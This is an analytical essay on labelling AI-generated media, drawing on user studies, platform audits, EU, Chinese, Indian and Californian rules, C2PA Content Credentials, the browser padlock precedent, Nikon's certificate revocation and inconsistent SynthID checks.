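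A stronger reason for concern is that an authentic picture can illustrate a false claim. Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts, six of each kind:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-generated image** | Less credible with labels | Less credible with labels |
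| **Human-made image** | No label to read | More credible when AI images had labels |

One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI image, and a third saw some labels on the wrong images. The labels made false claims with AI images less credible, as intended, but false claims with human-made images became more credible when labels were in use. People seem to have taken a missing label as support for the claim, although it meant only that nobody had flagged the image as AI-generated.

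Better coverage would not fix this, because even if every AI image were correctly labelled, an old flood photograph passed off as today's news would carry no label. The break-even formula does not account for this problem because it counts only AI images.

The experiment may exaggerate how often this happens. Participants were asked to look for false claims, and those in the label groups were told that the platform had a labelling system. Half the pictures were AI-generated, and half the claims were false. Someone scrolling through holiday photographs would have less reason to think about what a missing label means.

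### What readers take an AI label to say

Readers can apply an AI image's label to the claim it accompanies, even when the claim is true and the label describes only the image. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people believed true claims less when the accompanying AI image was labelled, and *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same for political news. People in the second study were also less willing to share the posts.

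True posts with AI images seem to be rare so far. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough of them, so they took false posts with AI images and rewrote the captions to make them true. The problem will grow if news organisations use more AI illustrations, because readers may lose trust in an accurate article when the editor labels its AI picture, but not when the editor leaves out the label.

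True headlines also lose credibility when they carry an AI label, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026). A study it cites, by Altay and Gilardi, linked this loss to readers' assumption that AI had done all the work. A more detailed label might correct that assumption but could create other problems. In another study LeeYouk cites, detailed disclosures about AI in news led people to check sources more often but trust the news less, although they said they preferred the detail.

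The Debrief reports that, in a study in the *Journal of Science Communication*, AI labels on science posts made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. The image experiments found the opposite for misinformation, so a label's effect on a political picture may not predict its effect on a science post.

Even when people believe an AI label, it may not change how they respond to an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave people messages about public policies, telling some that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and a third group nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far their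 views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

Readers may still have understood the label, since an argument for a policy can be just as good whether a person or a machine wrote it. A news photograph, however, is evidence of an event only if a camera was there, so people may be right to give an AI label more weight on a photograph than on an opinion piece. But governments should not expect labels to do much to limit AI-written political persuasion.

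Wrong labels are also hard for viewers to catch. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded brain activity and eye movements while 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces. The faces were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label, and some of the labels were wrong. Brain responses changed with the labels but did not differ between real and generated faces, so the faces themselves gave viewers little help in judging where they came from.

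Most participants in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues thought users would lose trust in a labelling system that made even occasional mistakes. When asked which mistake was worse, 22 per cent chose a missing label on an AI image, 12 per cent chose a false label on a human-made image, and 32 per cent thought them equally bad. About three-quarters of the people who had seen labels in the experiment still wanted them on real platforms.

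### Evidence from real platforms

All the estimates of extra trust in unlabelled content come from surveys in which people judged posts one after another. Pennycook and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Facebook had made it very hard for outside researchers to run such studies on its site. Later field studies have measured what happens to labelled posts, but no published field experiment seems to have measured belief in unlabelled ones.

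The best field evidence is about engagement. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared how people responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content, and found that disclosure reduced engagement.

The 2026 journal version adds eight experiments on the reasons for the loss. People felt less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Disclosures that showed more effort reduced the loss. People did not seem to think the content was worse, and general dislike of AI did not explain the result.

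Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer's *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two online experiments with 325 and 371 people. The same content got less engagement when it carried an AI label. The drop was smaller when the label said that AI had only enhanced the content, according to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*.

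Likes don't measure belief, since someone may scroll past a labelled cartoon because it seems lazy, without ever having thought it was real. But the loss of engagement gives creators a reason not to disclose, which lowers coverage. Forgers have a further reason. Pawelczyk and colleagues estimate that a forger who avoids the label escapes a 0.091 fall in belief and may also gain up to 0.019 from the labels on other people's pictures.

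To make disclosure more attractive, LeeYouk let creators explain how and why they had used AI and build a public record of these explanations. In a small trial with 15 creators and 15 viewers, creators said this helped them explain their choices. Viewers used the records to judge whom to trust, but those who approved of a creator's disclosure did not always believe what the picture showed.

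## Platform labels for AI-generated content

Disclosing AI use reduces the engagement creators get, so a platform that relies only on uploaders to disclose it will miss many of the posts that matter most. Large platforms therefore also look for marks that AI tools leave in files, and some run software that analyzes the picture or sound itself.

### How a platform decides

Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube require uploaders to declare realistic AI-generated content, but an uploader who means to deceive can leave it undeclared. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, long relied mainly on these declarations to label video. According to *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, a March 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, a video got a label only if the uploader declared it or someone escalated it to Meta's policy team.

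A Facebook page posted a fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa two days into the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The video had more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed the reports. The page was eligible to earn money from its viewers.

Platforms can label some AI-generated content without the uploader's help, because many AI tools write a line into a file's metadata stating that AI generated it. The line has to survive until the upload, which it won't if someone takes a screenshot, and the platform has to look for it in the right place. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, found that toolmakers and platforms had not agreed on where to put it. Meta's tool put the line among a photograph's ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it inside Content Credentials, using different versions of the format.

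| Image made with | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tools | Labelled | Labelled | Probably missed |
| Google's tools | Labelled | Missed | Probably missed |
| Meta's tools | Missed | Labelled | Some labelled |

If a platform cannot read the mark that identifies a post as AI-generated, the post goes up as normal, and neither the uploader nor the viewers can tell that a label is missing.

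Detection software can identify AI-generated files that have no mark. YouTube began using such software to label videos in May 2026 (YouTube, *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, 2026), and X was testing a similar system in November (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026).

Even accurate detection software can produce many false labels when most uploads are human-made. Suppose 100,000 of a million uploads are AI-generated, and the software catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 2 per cent of the rest. It labels 90,000 AI items correctly and 18,000 human-made ones wrongly, so one label in six is false. If only 10,000 of the million are AI-generated, more than two-thirds of the labels are false.

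Nobody outside the companies seems to know their labeling error rates. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that platforms have wrongly flagged plenty of work by people who pride themselves on not using AI, but it gives no count. YouTube lets creators remove a label they think is wrong, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file's Content Credentials show that it is fully AI-generated. This protects honest creators from the software's mistakes, but it also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels, so outside those two cases YouTube is again relying on the uploader's word.

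### "Made with AI"

Meta's "Made with AI" label, its best-known labelling mistake, grew out of a case that involved no AI. Someone had edited a clip of President Biden to suggest inappropriate behaviour, and Meta left it up because its rules covered only AI alterations. The Oversight Board then advised Meta to label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Meta began adding the label to posts in May 2024, but the Biden clip would not have qualified for it.

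Photographers soon found the notice on real pictures. Peter Yan's photograph of Mount Fuji received it after he used an AI tool to remove a rubbish bin. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, suspected that a change to Adobe's crop tool had triggered the notice on another photograph, according to Mezha, a technology news site.

PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) reports that Instagram labelled a picture "Made with AI" after the photography site removed a tiny speck from it with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Photoshop. Removing the same speck with any of three other tools produced no label, although the pictures looked the same. Instagram also did not label the first version after it was pasted into a new document and saved again. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) reports that another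 AI-powered tool, Generative Remove, did not trigger the label.

The notice therefore depended on which program a photographer had used and how they saved the file. Anyone who knew how could easily avoid it, including people with something to hide. An honest photographer who didn't know how could get the same label as someone who had generated a whole scene.

Meta renamed the notice "AI info" in July 2024. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a summary of Meta's own account, says the new name was meant to cover content edited with AI as well as content made with it. Meta did not change which images got the notice, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). That September, Meta moved the notice on images that had only been edited with AI into a menu.

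"AI info" is less often false than "Made with AI" because it is a weaker claim. It also gives viewers less information unless they click on it, and very few do. In 29 days of October 2024, the notice appeared on Facebook more than 380 billion times, and people clicked on it or took some other action about 26 million times, roughly once per 15,000 appearances. The scannable codes on American bioengineered food had the same weakness.

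### Tests from outside

The clearest evidence of how often platforms miss AI content comes from journalists who generated their own and posted it. They knew the correct label for every item, whereas researchers who collect other people's posts have to judge which ones are AI-generated.

In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported a test in which it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33 per cent. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs.

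The same month, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) described a smaller test. Reporters made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, checked that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube added a disclosure, "Altered or synthetic content", and viewers had to open the video's description to see it. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials, so viewers could not check the file's origin themselves. One video is not enough to estimate a reliable rate for any platform, but it is unlikely that all eight removed the credentials by coincidence.

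Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools:

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. The figure of 67 per cent is about what we would expect from a platform that recognised everything from two of the three toolmakers, which fits IPTC's explanation. Instagram's 14 per cent falls between the two estimates (11 and 17 per cent) of the share of fakes a platform must label to avoid raising average belief in them.

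These were easy cases, because the pictures came from large companies that had promised to mark their output. A forger can choose a tool that leaves no mark. On the other hand, many ordinary users declare their AI content, which raises the labeled share of all AI posts but probably adds few labels to deceptive ones.

Results for real posts are similar. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About half of the AI content on TikTok had a label. On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 AI posts, three of which were labelled. Instagram's web version did not show its AI label at all. The researchers identified AI content by looking at it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

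Tests since August 2026, when the European rules took effect, have been small. In October, YouTube Music introduced a label for songs made mainly with generative AI (Hutchinson, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, 2026). Two weeks later, Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026) checked nine uploads by three acts that the music press had described as AI-made and found no labels. This is weak evidence, because the label was still being introduced and the testers had not found a labelled song to confirm that their method could detect one.

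### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, which supply AI systems, to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read. Deployers, which use the systems, must visibly label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

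The act leaves out two groups that matter a great deal for social media. Its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 50 also does not apply to platforms that only distribute AI content, as Stanusch and colleagues point out. Very large platforms have to reduce serious risks under the Digital Services Act, the law under which the Commission fined X. That act lists prominent marks on deepfakes as one measure they may take. Other governments have put more direct duties on platforms:

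| | What platforms must do |
|---|---|
| China, since September 2025 | Check files for marks, and label posts as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content |
| India, since February 2026 | Have large platforms ask uploaders to declare AI content, use technical means to check the answers, and label it |
| California, from January 2027 | Have large platforms show users the origin data in a file, and not knowingly remove it |

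China's three label levels show how strong the evidence is that content is AI-generated, which Meta's single notice did not. A mark in the file leads to a firm label, the uploader's declaration to a weaker one, and the platform's own suspicion to the weakest. Viewers can tell these levels apart if they learn what the wording means. California's rule would forbid the practice that the Washington Post found on all eight platforms.

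The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on how providers and deployers can comply. The code generally requires providers to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers. TikTok and X are not on the list.

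National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, check most compliance with Article 50. Since the EU amended the act in 2026, the Commission's AI Office has supervised AI systems built into very large platforms, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office would therefore supervise Meta's image generator inside Instagram, but Article 50 gives it no power to make Instagram label a picture that a user made elsewhere.

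Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that have not signed must show that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more frequent requests for information. Signing does not prove compliance, and authorities can still investigate a signatory.

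A company joins the code by emailing a completed form to the Commission. Four fictitious firms once joined Energy Star's list of partners about as easily. The code's list could similarly mislead anyone who takes a listing as evidence that someone has tested the company's marks.

### Compared with refrigerators and cereal

A platform that relies on uploaders to declare AI-generated content resembles Energy Star before its reform, when officials accepted manufacturers' own figures. Marks that AI tools embed in files are an improvement, closer to a laboratory report, because the toolmaker usually has no stake in a particular post. But Energy Star withholds its label from a product without a report, whereas a platform shows an unmarked picture without a warning, so people can avoid the warning by removing the mark.

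Energy Star's reform also added checks on products already on sale. No regulator is known to make such checks on platforms' labels, and audits by journalists are the closest equivalent. By March, after the first of these audits, Google was adding Content Credentials more consistently and most platforms had improved, though the audit may not have been the reason.

Energy Star's repeat measurements would not work for platform labels, because no test reliably shows whether an unmarked photograph came from a camera. Checks on real posts therefore leave many cases in doubt, which makes it harder to prove that a platform was wrong.

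A comparison with compulsory food labels suggests a different weakness in AI labels. In Chile, the company that makes a cereal prints the warning octagon on the box, and the box reaches the shopper intact. The EU requires makers of AI tools to mark their output but does not clearly require platforms to keep the mark. A platform can remove the metadata and show the picture without a label, even if the toolmaker complied with the law. California's rule covers how platforms handle this metadata.

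Chile's food companies also changed their recipes to avoid octagonal warning labels, but that left their food with less sugar. Photographers who avoided "Made with AI" by choosing another tool produced the same picture. A label on process encourages people to change the process, which doesn't help viewers if the picture is just as accurate or misleading as before. The EU's rules reduce this problem by exempting minor edits from the marking requirement. Removing a speck should not need a mark, but somebody still has to decide which edits are minor.

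### What platforms gain and lose

Platforms decide how to label AI-generated content, and they also earn money from it. Stanusch and colleagues found AI content in about a quarter of TikTok's top search results. Accounts that specialise in producing such content automatically had posted more than 80 per cent of it. Since labels reduce engagement, thorough labelling could reduce a platform's views and advertising. It could also make the platform look more artificial than a competitor that labels very little.

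Labelling benefits platforms too. Users say they want to know what is real, and a feed full of undisclosed fakes may eventually drive some of them away. Meta also presents labels as a matter of clarity. Reinisch, in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warns that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people. The mothers in Santiago who stopped noticing octagons are some evidence for this concern. But fewer labels would also suit Meta commercially, so Meta should not decide alone how many are enough.

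How much a platform loses by labelling AI content depends partly on how it treats labelled posts. YouTube says a label alone does not affect whether it recommends a video or lets it earn money, which removes one reason for creators to hide AI use. Instagram goes further by penalising concealment. In September 2026 it stopped recommending unlabelled profiles that feature an AI-generated person, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. On 2 December Meta extended the penalty to undeclared realistic AI posts on Instagram and Facebook. It reduces the reach of those it detects and stops recommending accounts that repeatedly post them, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*.

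Whether such a penalty works depends on how often Meta catches people. Let L be the share of views a creator loses by declaring AI use, D the share lost if caught hiding it, and q the chance of being caught. Declaring is the better choice only if:

q × D > L

Suppose a label reduces a creator's views by 10 per cent and being caught without one reduces them by 60 per cent. If Meta caught 14 per cent of undeclared posts, the share Instagram labelled in March, a creator who hid AI use would lose only 8.4 per cent of views on average, so one who cared only about views would hide it. If Meta caught 30 per cent, the average loss from hiding it would be 18 per cent, and the same creator would do better to declare. The new detection may be much better than in March, and losing recommendations for a whole account would increase the loss from being caught, but no outside test has yet measured either.

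More aggressive detection will also wrongly flag more honest users. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). A photographer whose real picture loses reach can ask for a review or declare that the picture is AI-generated. If reviews are slow, a false declaration may be the quickest way to restore that reach, and the penalty would then lead photographers to put AI labels on real photographs.

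### Could regulators test in secret?

Regulators could copy Indicator's method cheaply by making AI images with different tools, posting them from ordinary accounts on different devices, and recording which ones got a label. About 400 posts on each platform would be enough to estimate its labelling rate to within five percentage points, if the testers chose the combinations of tools and devices at random. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, told Indicator that researchers and regulators need to run such audits regularly.

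The published audits mostly measure missing labels. A regulator should also count false labels by posting untouched photographs and ones with only a speck removed, because a platform tested without real photographs could get a perfect score by labelling everything. The regulator should also post some AI images with their marks stripped out, to test the platform's own detection.

Secret tests have some risks and limits. A fabricated news picture could fool real users, so testers should use harmless subjects and delete the posts afterwards. Test accounts may also break a platform's rules on authentic identity, and the platform might learn to recognise them. The results would show only how platforms treat the testers' own posts. Finding out how many deceptive posts by other people go unlabelled would still require a sample of real posts, like the one Stanusch and colleagues collected.

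The EU's general law on market surveillance already lets authorities obtain product samples under a false identity, and the AI Act applies that law to AI systems. An authority could therefore subscribe to an image generator as an ordinary customer and check whether its pictures have the required marks.

The power is less clear for platforms, where the Digital Services Act relies mainly on risk reports, requests for information and a yearly independent audit. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. But testing labels doesn't require access to a company's systems, so the Commission could appoint its own testers and compare their results with the auditor's.

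## Content Credentials and the browser padlock

Content Credentials, the signed records that follow the C2PA standard, are among the marks that platforms look for in uploaded files. Platforms use them mainly to find AI-generated images, but a photographer can also use one as a positive label to show that a picture came from a camera. The closest precedent is the padlock that browsers used to display beside a web address. It relied on the same kind of digital signature, and nearly everyone who used the web saw it.

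### How signing works

A signing camera computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one pixel changes. It puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with details such as the time and the camera model. It then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. The matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not make a new one. A company called a certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to its holder, and vouches for that link.

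Young and colleagues list the checks that a reader's software then makes. It looks for a signed manifest in the file, confirms the signature, and checks that the signer's certificate is valid and on a list of trusted signers. Finally, it recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the hash in the manifest. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the record may cover several steps.

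| What someone does to a signed picture | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Changes a pixel | Fails, because the hashes differ |
| Changes the date in the record | Fails, because the signature no longer matches |
| Replaces the record and signs it with an unknown key | Fails, because the signer is not on the list |
| Removes the record | Nothing to check |
| Gets a trusted camera or program to sign a false record | Passes |

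A picture that passes a Content Credentials check has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. The record's accuracy at signing depends on the signer and the equipment. A camera pointed at a screen can truthfully record that it took a photograph, even if the image on the screen is fake.

Sony's cameras have a partial defence against photographs of screens. They record depth when the shutter opens, which can show that the subject was three-dimensional, though sometimes the system cannot tell. Stout notes in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that even this does not guarantee that the content is factual, since people can still stage a scene. heise online's *Photo news* argues that photographs of screens are a smaller threat than people suppose. A picture of the US president by an unknown person in a distant village would have little credibility, signed or not, whereas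 one by a well-known agency photographer at the White House would have a good deal. On this view, the signature mainly lets photographers with good reputations attach those reputations securely to their pictures.

### What people thought the padlock meant

The padlock indicated that the connection between browser and website was encrypted, so nobody in between could read or change the data. To get the certificate needed for the padlock, a site's owner usually had to prove only that they controlled the web address. A fraudster who registered a misspelled version of a bank's address could therefore get a certificate for it cheaply.

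In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 people about the browser padlock. Only 11 per cent gave just the intended meaning, while 59 per cent gave that meaning and added others, and 30 per cent had different expectations. About half thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site, and 30 per cent thought the site respected their privacy.

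The researchers also showed participants an unfamiliar web shop and asked whether they would order plants from it. Among those who saw a padlock and mentioned it, 89 per cent would have ordered, compared with 69 per cent of those who did not mention it. This is false assurance, because a shop with an encrypted connection can still take the money and send nothing.

Other participants saw the same shop without a padlock. About a quarter of them noticed it was missing, and only around a fifth of those would have ordered. So among people who relied on the mark, lacking it hurt an honest shop more than having it helped. When the researchers showed them the browser's panel with more information about the site, 78 per cent trusted the shop after all.

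Fraudsters had also adopted the padlock. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues quote a security company's estimate that 82.7 per cent of phishing attacks, in which a fake site collects passwords or card numbers, used certificates in early 2021. Google later reported that over 95 per cent of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows were encrypted, according to Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites*.

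These figures come from different years and count different things, but together they roughly show how strong the padlock was as evidence. If 95 per cent of honest pages and 82.7 per cent of phishing pages had one, seeing it multiplied the odds that a page was honest by only 0.95 ÷ 0.827, or about 1.15. A missing padlock was much stronger evidence. Only 5 per cent of honest pages lacked one, compared with 17.3 per cent of phishing pages, so its absence divided the odds by about 3.5.

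Google had planned since 2018 to treat secure connections as the default and stop marking them. *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), on the Chromium Blog, announced the end of the padlock, and Chrome 117 replaced it with a symbol of two sliders that does not suggest trustworthiness. Google said that nearly all phishing sites used encryption by then. TRUSTe's seal had failed because untrustworthy sites were more eager to buy it, whereas the padlock stopped distinguishing between sites because almost all of them had one.

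Browsers could retire the padlock because encryption had become standard on websites. Signing is nowhere near standard for photographs, and it may never become so in the same way. People with old cameras may have to buy new ones to sign their photographs, whereas adding a certificate to an old website can be done in an afternoon.

### The stricter certificates

Certificate authorities also sold a stricter product, the Extended Validation certificate, for which they confirmed the legal entity behind a website. The process took days or weeks and cost more. In return, browsers displayed the company's legal name beside the address. Customers were supposed to notice that the name was missing from an otherwise perfect copy of their bank's site.

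Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web’s Identity Crisis*, tested whether they did. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the name from a random 1 per cent of people using the standard version of Chrome, who saw only a padlock, and compared them with another 1 per cent who still saw it. Each group included millions of installations.

Hiding the name made no clear difference to most of what people did, including how often they submitted forms, used saved card details or downloaded files. But people who could see the name clicked on it more often to open the site information panel. Hiding the name also slightly reduced visits to one of the 20 most visited sites with these certificates. In separate surveys of more than 1,800 people, Thompson and colleagues found no evidence that the name made anyone more comfortable logging in.

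All of these researchers worked for Google, which decides what Chrome displays, but an experiment of this size would probably have detected any large effect. Its main limitation is that people were visiting genuine sites at their usual addresses. A missing name might matter more on a site with a strange address, where people might notice it and look more closely.

Even people who read the name could be misled. The finance site mint.com displayed the name of its owner, "Intuit Inc.", which a customer might not recognise. Other researchers had shown that an attacker could obtain a certificate with a misleading company name. The check confirmed that a legal entity existed but did not assess whether the company was honest.

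The C2PA is now introducing grades of its own. Under version 2.3 of its standard, a certificate can reflect how secure the signing device or program is. When Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, some of the levels were still to come, and there was no guidance on how to show them to readers. Millions of people did not react to a company name in the address bar, so few are likely to notice a small difference between two grades of camera signature.

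Platforms could instead hide records with a low grade, but then photographers with cheaper equipment would lose their label. For websites, Thompson and colleagues recommend prominent warnings when something is wrong instead of quiet marks when all is well. Such warnings could work for a picture whose signature fails or whose signer has lost its certificate. They would not help with pictures that have no record, because software cannot tell a forgery from a photograph taken with an ordinary camera.

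### Nikon's revoked certificates

In August 2025 Nikon released a firmware update that let its Z6III camera sign its pictures. Nikon said the service was mainly for media organisations and creators whose work needs a high level of trust. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could sign pictures it had not taken, because one of its functions accepted image data from elsewhere and treated the result as a new photograph.

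Horshack first obtained a signature for a picture taken by a camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that some weeks later the Z6III signed an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. The certificate was genuine, and nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography, but the camera had not taken the picture. Similarly, certified organic farmers sold conventional grain as their own harvest.

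Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It then revoked every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports. It told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid proof of origin. Nikon acted far more decisively than TRUSTe, which revoked two certifications in ten years, but photographers who had done nothing wrong lost the proof for their real pictures.

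The false pictures still passed on some checking sites. Revoking a certificate does not change files that are already signed, so the checking software has to look up whether the certificate is still valid. The available tools could do this, but not by default. When Horshack turned the lookup on, the false pictures failed. The suspension had a similar gap, because a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service.

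Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one open-source checking tool to make the lookup a standard step. Nikon also switched off its checking service for all its cameras. heise online judged that the harm was probably minor, since few people used the system yet. It called on the companies behind the standard to test one another's firmware for such gaps, as refrigerator makers test their rivals' models, even if that delays new products.

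The service has been off for more than a year. It was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), and Stout wrote on 2 December that it had not returned.

### Combining three methods

Because a record is easy to remove, a signer can add a watermark or store a fingerprint to help software find the record again. Young and colleagues worked out how far the three methods could be trusted together, assuming that a company had made and signed the picture on secure servers. They counted three possible results for the record and five each for the watermark and the fingerprint. Attacks and errors could produce 60 combinations of these results, and 20 of them justified high confidence.

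All 20 fit one of two situations. In the first, the attached record passes every check, which is sufficient by itself. In the second, the record is gone, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the picture. A fingerprint cannot establish high confidence by itself because it is designed to match similar pictures, so two different pictures can have the same one.

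The combinations are not equally common, so 20 out of 60 does not mean a success rate of one in three. Most files in circulation have no record, watermark or fingerprint to find. The second situation is also stricter than it sounds. When a platform shrinks or compresses a picture, a good watermark survives but the hash changes, so the watermark leads to a record that no longer matches. Young and colleagues would show such results only to forensic specialists, who can weigh them alongside other evidence.

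The assumption about secure servers matters just as much, because a company that runs an image generator controls both the generator and the signing key, whereas a camera's owner has physical control of the camera. Phones are easier to secure than cameras because Android and iOS can detect tampering with the system and protect the signing program from the owner. Desktop computers are the hardest to secure. The methods therefore work better for proving that an AI image came from a particular company than for proving that a news photograph came from a camera.

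Even an accurate record can mislead if software displays too little of it. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can use an AI tool to change a trivial detail. The tool correctly records the edit, but a careless platform then labels the whole picture as AI-generated. Meta's "Made with AI" notice mislabeled photographers' work this way by accident. The review's remedy is to show readers a small copy of the original and mark the area that changed, so they can judge whether the edit matters.

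Microsoft helped found the C2PA, which makes the review's frank account of the weaknesses more persuasive. But the company made no binding commitment to adopt the recommendations in its own products, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not take part in the review, said that deceiving the public would be "significantly harder" if the whole industry adopted the recommendations, though skilled individuals and governments could still get around them.

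### Who sets the rules

In January 2025 the C2PA had more than 200 members and a steering committee of eleven, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts. The eleven were Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. Several of them make AI image generators, and Google and Meta also run platforms that decide whether users see the records. Sony, which sells signing licences to photographers, co-chairs the committee as of December 2026, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*.

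This arrangement gives companies that profit from the label control over its rules, which is the condition for label capture, but it does not show that they have shaped the rules in their favour. Anyone may read and use the standard for free, and the members' interests conflict. A camera maker may gain from strict security requirements that sell new cameras, while an AI company may prefer rules that are cheap to follow. But none of the eleven was a consumer group, a photographers' association or a human rights organisation. The board that advises the US government on organic standards has seats for consumers and environmentalists, and industry still found other ways to influence those rules.

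The list of trusted signers gives the coalition more power than the text of the standard does. Anyone can write a record in the right format, but software that checks records against the official list will not recognise the signature unless the list covers its certificate. Since 2025 a conformance programme has decided who qualifies. It assesses certificate authorities and the products that create or check records, and publishes a register of those that pass. It also governs how authorities issue and revoke certificates.

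In organic farming, the government sets the standard and accredits the certifiers, but for Content Credentials an industry coalition does both. Young and colleagues urge the coalition to update the list whenever an incident comes to light, and to have people continually attack its specifications and products to find weaknesses. The Nikon case suggests why checking conformity with a specification may not be enough. The record on the pug was in the right format with a genuine signature, and someone discovered the problem only by trying to cheat the camera. Government investigators likewise learned how weak Energy Star's checks were by posing as dishonest applicants.

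### Who can read a watermark

Anyone with the right software can check a C2PA signature, and two people who check the same file against the same trust list should get the same answer. Checking for a watermark usually depends on a detector that the company behind the watermark controls.

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X that showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during an arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene, with Levy Armstrong looking composed. Reporters wanted to know whether someone had used Google's AI to alter the picture. Google's tools add an invisible watermark called SynthID, and the company directs the public to its chatbot, Gemini, to check for it. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes three attempts:

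| Attempt | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|
| First | SynthID indicated that Google's AI had probably made or altered the picture |
| Second, after publication | The picture was an authentic photograph (no mention of SynthID) |
| Third, less than an hour later | SynthID indicated that Google's AI had not made the picture |

The picture was certainly doctored. Levy Armstrong's lawyer had been there and said there were no tears, and the White House did not dispute the alteration. It remains unknown whether Google's tools were involved. The detector may have given a false positive or missed a real watermark. The chatbot may also have misreported the detector's result, since its second answer did not mention the detector. Google said it could not reproduce the first result and never explained the discrepancy. The Intercept had no independent way to test the file.

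No outsider could repeat the test on this picture, whereas a rival can buy the same refrigerator and measure it again. Reliance on the same technology is also growing. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading watermarks that use SynthID. A shared system would save people from checking a picture with half a dozen tools, but a fault would affect the output of all these companies.

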